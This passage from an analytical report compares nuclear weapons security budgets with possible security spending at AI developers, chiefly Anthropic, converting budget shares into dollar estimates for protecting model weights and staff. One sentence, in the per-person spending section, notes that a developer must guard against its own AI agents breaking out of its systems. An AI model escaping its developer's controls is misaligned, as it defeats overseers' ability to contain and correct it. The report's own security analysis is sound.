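Two other works look at the nuclear sector more directly. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how the government separated working groups, housed scientists' families and monitored their communications during the Manhattan Project. It then discusses the security, infrastructure and staff an AI project on that scale would need. A later RAND report uses case studies of the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to examine how regulators get companies to follow security standards. This comparison of rules could be more useful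 to a government than a budget percentage.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. In 2024, Anthropic named nuclear security among several fields it hoped to learn from, but expected none to be a perfect match (*Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*).

### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic's most specific published number on security is a share of staff. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 sets out a security standard called ASL-3 for models that pose certain dangers, such as seriously helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic expected this standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work.

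The range is hard to use as a budget figure because it counts people but not equipment, software or outside services, and "security-adjacent" could cover a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called the estimate vague and scored Anthropic at 10 percent on whether its security requirements have quantitative thresholds. The standard also excludes state programs that specifically target the company, for example by recruiting an insider, although the nuclear comparison seems most relevant to these attackers.

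Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Whether Anthropic reached the 5 to 10 percent range is unconfirmed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a temporary reassignment that began in April 2026. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers into safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Most teams had finished by early summer. Assuming each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their work would cost $37.5 million, about 0.4 percent of the company's operating costs in the second quarter. The paused features and diverted research probably cost more, but neither would be recorded as security spending.

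Delays are another cost of this kind. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against weight theft. The company disclosed the delay in the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay was at least six weeks and gave better alignment as a second reason, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Only part of the delay is therefore a security cost, and there is no dollar figure for any of it.

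We have not confirmed whether Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a total for security or for computing. Companies don't have to report security as a separate expense, so a missing security total would not be surprising.

Secrecy may be another reason for the lack of figures. Anthropic redacts parts of its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety and security goals, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. That is a good reason to withhold details but a weaker reason to withhold total spending, since NNSA publishes its security budget site by site, with separate national amounts for guards, sensors and clearances.

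### Converting the shares into dollars

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter results from Anthropic's amended filing. Revenue was $16,956 million and the operating loss was $567 million, so operating costs were $17,523 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

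The next table multiplies several versions of the cost base by the narrow share (6.1 percent) and the combined share (7.9 percent) of enacted FY2026 Weapons Activities. Amounts are in millions of dollars for one quarter. The last two rows assume a fraction for computing, because Anthropic's total computing cost is unconfirmed.

| Anthropic's costs, third quarter of 2026 | Cost base | Security at 6.1% | Security at 7.9% |
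|---|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | 17,523 | 1,071 | 1,378 |
| Without donation matching | 15,523 | 949 | 1,220 |
| Also without short-term computing | 10,523 | 643 | 827 |
| Without donation matching, if computing is half of the rest | 7,762 | 474 | 610 |
| Without donation matching, if computing is three-quarters of the rest | 3,881 | 237 | 305 |

Donation matching should be excluded because it has nothing to do with running the company's systems. Whether to exclude computing matters much more, because it plausibly makes up half or more of operating costs. Short-term computing commitments alone were 29 percent, and that figure leaves out everything Anthropic bought under multi-year contracts.

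OpenAI also seems to spend a large fraction of its budget on computing. It had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which takes the figures from press reports of OpenAI's audited statement. Applying the two nuclear percentages to OpenAI's total costs gives a security budget of $2.1 billion or $2.7 billion for the year. Excluding the Microsoft payments, some of which may not be for computing, would cut that budget roughly in half.

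One argument for removing computing is that renting twice as many chips does not double the number of secrets to protect. Cloud companies also have to guard their own data centers and presumably pass the cost on to customers. Part of a developer's computing bill is therefore already security spending, hidden much as guard wages were in the weapons laboratories' overhead before FY2001.

The argument for keeping short-term computing in Anthropic's costs is consistency, since Weapons Activities includes supercomputers, factories and uranium plants, and the nuclear shares would be higher without them. Removing only the roughly $2,318 million that Congress provided in FY2026 for the large uranium and plutonium projects raises the narrow share to 6.9 percent and the combined share to 8.9 percent. Applying these shares to Anthropic's costs without donations or short-term computing gives $726 million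 and $933 million. Anyone who excludes computing should probably adjust the nuclear shares in a similar way, though construction is only loosely comparable to renting chips.

A fixed percentage also works poorly when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's operating costs, calculated from the revenue and operating results in its filings, were $6,398 million in the first quarter, $10,581 million in the second and $17,523 million in the third. At 6.1 percent, the security budget would have risen from $391 million to $647 million to $1,071 million within the same year. A company probably could not hire and vet people that quickly. If there was no donation charge in the second quarter, the third-quarter charge alone would account for more than a quarter of the last increase.

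At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend about $70.1 billion a year, 3.4 times the Weapons Activities budget enacted for FY2026. Applying the combined share to that spending would give Anthropic an annual security budget of $5.5 billion, also 3.4 times the $1,602.0 million NNSA gets to protect eight sites and their networks. Matching NNSA's amount would take only 2.3 percent of Anthropic's costs, and matching the security budget of Y-12, the largest of any site, would take 0.3 percent.

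Those much smaller percentages may be more accurate. If security costs are largely fixed, as they seem to be at the weapons sites, a company that spends several times as much as the weapons complex could spend a smaller percentage of its budget on security and get a similar level of protection.

### Which parts of nuclear security carry over

The combined share includes the cost of guarding plutonium, which no AI developer has. The next table breaks the share down by element, as a percentage of enacted FY2026 Weapons Activities funding. The right-hand column is a judgment about each element's closest use at an AI developer.

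| Element | Percentage of Weapons Activities | Closest use at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.7 | Protecting weights, code and the systems that train and run models |
| Information security | 0.4 | Rules for handling training methods and other secrets |
| Personnel security | 0.4 | Vetting staff, controlling access, watching for insiders |
| Physical security systems | 1.2 | Sensors, locks and barriers at offices and data centers |
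| Security program operations and planning | 0.6 | Risk assessments, tests, incident reports |
| Protective forces | 3.3 | Data center guards, probably far fewer and less heavily armed |
| Nuclear material control and accountability | 0.3 | No exact counterpart; perhaps tracking copies of weights |
| Combined share | 7.9 | |

The first three elements, which protect information and the people who have access to it, together received $513.4 million, or 2.5 percent of Weapons Activities. Adding physical systems and planning brings the total to $872.2 million, or 4.3 percent. For Anthropic's third quarter, 2.5 percent of all operating costs is $441 million and 4.3 percent is $750 million. Excluding donation matching, and then computing at an assumed three-quarters of the remaining costs, reduces these amounts to $98 million and $166 million.

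The case for leaving out most of the guards is that a thief can copy weights over a network from another country, whereas someone who steals plutonium has to reach it, carry it out and get away, and armed officers can stop that at any point. The developer also still has the original weights after they are copied, so it may not notice the theft. Guards would help against someone who breaks into a data center to tamper with the machines, but that is only one of the 38 or so routes.

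The subset probably understates an AI developer's needs, however. NNSA can spend as little as 1.7 percent on cybersecurity partly because its most dangerous asset is a metal, which can't be stolen over the internet. At an AI developer, software has to do much of the work that guards and fences do at Pantex. Anthropic's measures in 2026 included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and tightening the isolated environments in which its workloads run. A developer that leaves out the guard money would need to put some of it into measures like these.

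Physical security may also become a larger cost. Anthropic added data center physical security to its goals in October 2026 because it was building more of its own data centers. It had also prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices, mainly to test how much they would slow people down, but had put off matching physical controls to prioritize other work. A company that rents all its computing can leave the physical security of data centers largely to its suppliers, so the 4.3 percent subset better suits a developer with its own data centers.

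Sandia, which mainly does design work, offers a rough check on these subsets. Its narrow share was 3.5 percent in FY2026, or 5.9 percent with all information technology and cybersecurity. The higher figure includes ordinary office computing, so a design laboratory facing foreign spies spends somewhere between the two. The 4.3 percent falls within that range, though Sandia's figures include its own guards.

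### Spending per person

Measuring security spending per worker avoids the problem of compute costs. NNSA's security line covers about 60,000 workers, so the enacted FY2026 amount is about $21,000 per person, or $27,000 with cybersecurity. The narrower information subset is about $8,600 per person, or $14,500 with physical systems and planning.

For a hypothetical AI developer with 5,000 employees, the results in millions of dollars per year are:

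| Items counted | Per person ($) | 5,000 employees ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, information security, personnel security | 8,600 | 43 |
| Plus physical systems and planning | 14,500 | 73 |
| Defense Nuclear Security | 21,000 | 104 |
| Defense Nuclear Security plus cybersecurity | 27,000 | 134 |

These amounts are much smaller than those converted by budget share. If the hypothetical developer had Anthropic's third-quarter costs, the combined share would come to $5.5 billion a year, about 41 times the $134 million in the last row. The two methods would give the same amount only if the company had about 206,000 employees. Weapons Activities comes to about $340,000 per worker, whereas a developer with 5,000 employees and Anthropic's costs would spend $14 million per employee, presumably mostly on computing.

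Per-person spending works reasonably well for badges, background checks, training and secure laptops, whose costs grow with the number of employees. It works badly for the model weights, which need the same protection whether 500 or 5,000 people work at the company. It also leaves out AI agents. Anthropic found in early 2026 that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access, and it now has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems. A weapons laboratory's budget provides no basis for estimating what that costs per agent.

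Annual security spending per employee, not counting cybersecurity, ranges from about $6,000 at the Kansas City site to $44,000 at the Nevada site. At those rates, an AI developer with 5,000 employees would spend $30 million to $220 million a year.

Anthropic's target of 5 to 10 percent of employees working on security can also be compared with staffing in the weapons complex, where guards alone number nearly 4 per 100 workers. Counting clearance, cybersecurity and planning staff would raise that ratio, but their numbers are unconfirmed. The company's target may therefore not be far from nuclear practice by headcount.

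At the hypothetical developer, a security staff of 5 to 10 percent of employees would be 250 to 500 people. At $1 million each per year, they would cost $250 million to $500 million, or 0.4 to 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annual costs at the third-quarter pace. A developer could therefore have a tenth of its staff in security and still spend far less than 6 percent of its budget on security, unless equipment and outside services cost several billion dollars.

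### How much the benchmark is worth

The weapons complex is a useful benchmark mainly because it has long had to protect secrets from foreign governments. Few private companies have had to plan for that, so typical corporate security budgets are probably too low a standard for an AI developer that wants to reach level 4 or 5. The nuclear figures are also public, cover about 25 years (with gaps), and come from an organization that doesn't sell security products.

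A warhead design, like an AI developer's secrets, is information, and much of it is in the heads of the people who work on it. RAND has extended its security levels to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than model weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people. NNSA's rules on classified matter and its Human Reliability Program deal with a similar problem. NNSA spends 0.8 percent of Weapons Activities on information and personnel security, which is one of the few public figures for what such work costs.

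But that 0.8 percent is low partly because NNSA gets help that a company can't buy. The US government has a clearance system, backed by criminal penalties for leaking secrets, and intelligence agencies that can warn a laboratory about a particular spy. *AI Security Priorities* recommends partnerships in which government experts test AI companies' defenses, including against methods that outsiders find hard to replicate. Without that help, a developer might spend more than the nuclear percentage and still be less secure.

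Changes in the denominator also cause problems. An AI developer that followed the narrow share from 6.1 percent enacted in FY2026 to 4.8 percent in the FY2027 request would cut its security budget by more than a fifth, even though the threat to AI models would not have changed. For Anthropic's third quarter, the difference is $237 million.

Spending is also only an input. Y-12 had the largest security budget of any weapons site in FY2010, and intruders still got in two years later. RAND's security levels at least give AI developers a scale for measuring outcomes. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 2026 Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but can't reliably stop skilled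 hackers working for a government.

A developer in that position would learn more from pricing the controls it lacks for level 4 than from any of the percentages here. If those controls came to 0.5 percent of its costs, the nuclear figures would be a reason to check the estimate for missing items, especially staff time and services included in the computing bill, but not a reason to spend the other 5 or 7 percent.
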